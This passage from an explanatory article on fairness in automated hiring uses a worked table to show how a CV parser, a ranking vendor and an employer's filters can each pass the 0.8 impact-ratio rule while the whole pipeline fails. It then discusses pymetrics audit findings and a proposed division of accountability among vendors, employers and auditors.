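Engineers mostly assess fairness by comparing groups, while many candidates ask whether an employer treated them properly as individuals. Some problems also occur before measurement begins. An applicant who gives up because the form doesn't list her foreign university is never counted in a selection rate. He et al. suggest measuring "input fairness", meaning who makes it into the applicant pool.

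Job seekers' wishes can also conflict. Some want a standard process that leaves no room for a recruiter's impressions, and others want someone to consider their circumstances. *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023), an interview study in the technology industry, found that recruiters and job seekers both wanted employers to assess people as "whole individuals" and worried about losing human contact. Assessing the whole person usually requires more data, which conflicts with the wish not to be profiled.

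The Reddit posts record suspicions, because rejected people rarely know why they were turned down. Nearly half of Reddit's users are American, and older, low-paid and manual workers are probably under-represented. The complaints are therefore better evidence of what employers fail to explain than of how often they discriminate. Unexplained silence is a problem whether or not there was any bias, and an employer can fix it without changing its ranking model.

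### Who is responsible when every part passes?

The firm that wrote the CV parser, the vendor that ranked the applicants and the employer that chose the filters all contributed to how the applicant with the two-column CV was treated. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* examines this division of work and makes the point, mentioned earlier, that parts can pass their own tests and still discriminate together. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply.

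| Step | Who controls it | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser reads the CV correctly | Supplier | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Ranking software advances the person | Vendor | 500 of 1,000 | 405 of 900 | 0.90 |
| Filter keeps the person | Employer | 300 of 500 | 219 of 405 | 0.90 |
| Whole system | Nobody alone | 300 of 1,000 | 219 of 1,000 | 0.73 |

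Each of the three firms passes the 0.8 rule of thumb on its own step, but the system as a whole fails. If any one of them removed the gap in its step, the overall ratio would rise to about 0.81, which would pass, so each can reasonably ask why it should be the one to make that change.

The supply-chain paper describes a fictional case in which no one can find the cause of unfair rejections. An employer licenses screening software, and eighteen months later the vendor buys the company that built the matching model. The version in use no longer matches the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the software is rejecting too many people from certain groups, the vendor blames the employer's cut-offs, the employer blames the model, and neither can see how the acquired company designed the model. The employer's annual audit had tested the parts separately, so everyone had met their obligations.

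Vendors can also pass a test by averaging over many jobs, which can hide bias in individual ones. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately and found that 10.6% of positions with enough data had a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. These disparities arose even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Their true extent is uncertain because only about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

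The supply-chain paper recommends dividing the work as follows.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Vendors | State which definition of fairness each part uses and where definitions conflict; record versions and updates; disclose whether applicants' data train models for other customers |
| Employers | Log the version, filters and manual changes behind each decision; set a level of bias at which they suspend the tool; offer human review; reconsider past candidates after finding a fault |
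| Auditors | Test the parts separately and together, before use, after updates and at least quarterly |
| Vendors and employers, by contract | Agree who repairs what, by when and at whose cost |

The duty to reconsider past candidates stands out because most remedies help only future applicants. Its authors acknowledge that the list as a whole is untested. A small employer with few applicants would get unreliable figures from quarterly audits and has little power to make a large vendor sign the contract. The law does not settle the matter either, since American courts are still deciding when vendors are liable.

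Responsibility could be divided by what each party can see and change. The employer chose the tool and is the only party the candidate dealt with, so it owes her the notice, the chance to correct errors and the answer, even if it has to get the answer from a vendor. But it sees only its own applicants, so it can't tell whether other employers are rejecting the same people. The vendor has records from many employers and could count the people its models reject everywhere.

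Vendors have little reason to publish such a count. Pymetrics gave researchers its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and that legislators consider making vendors give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.
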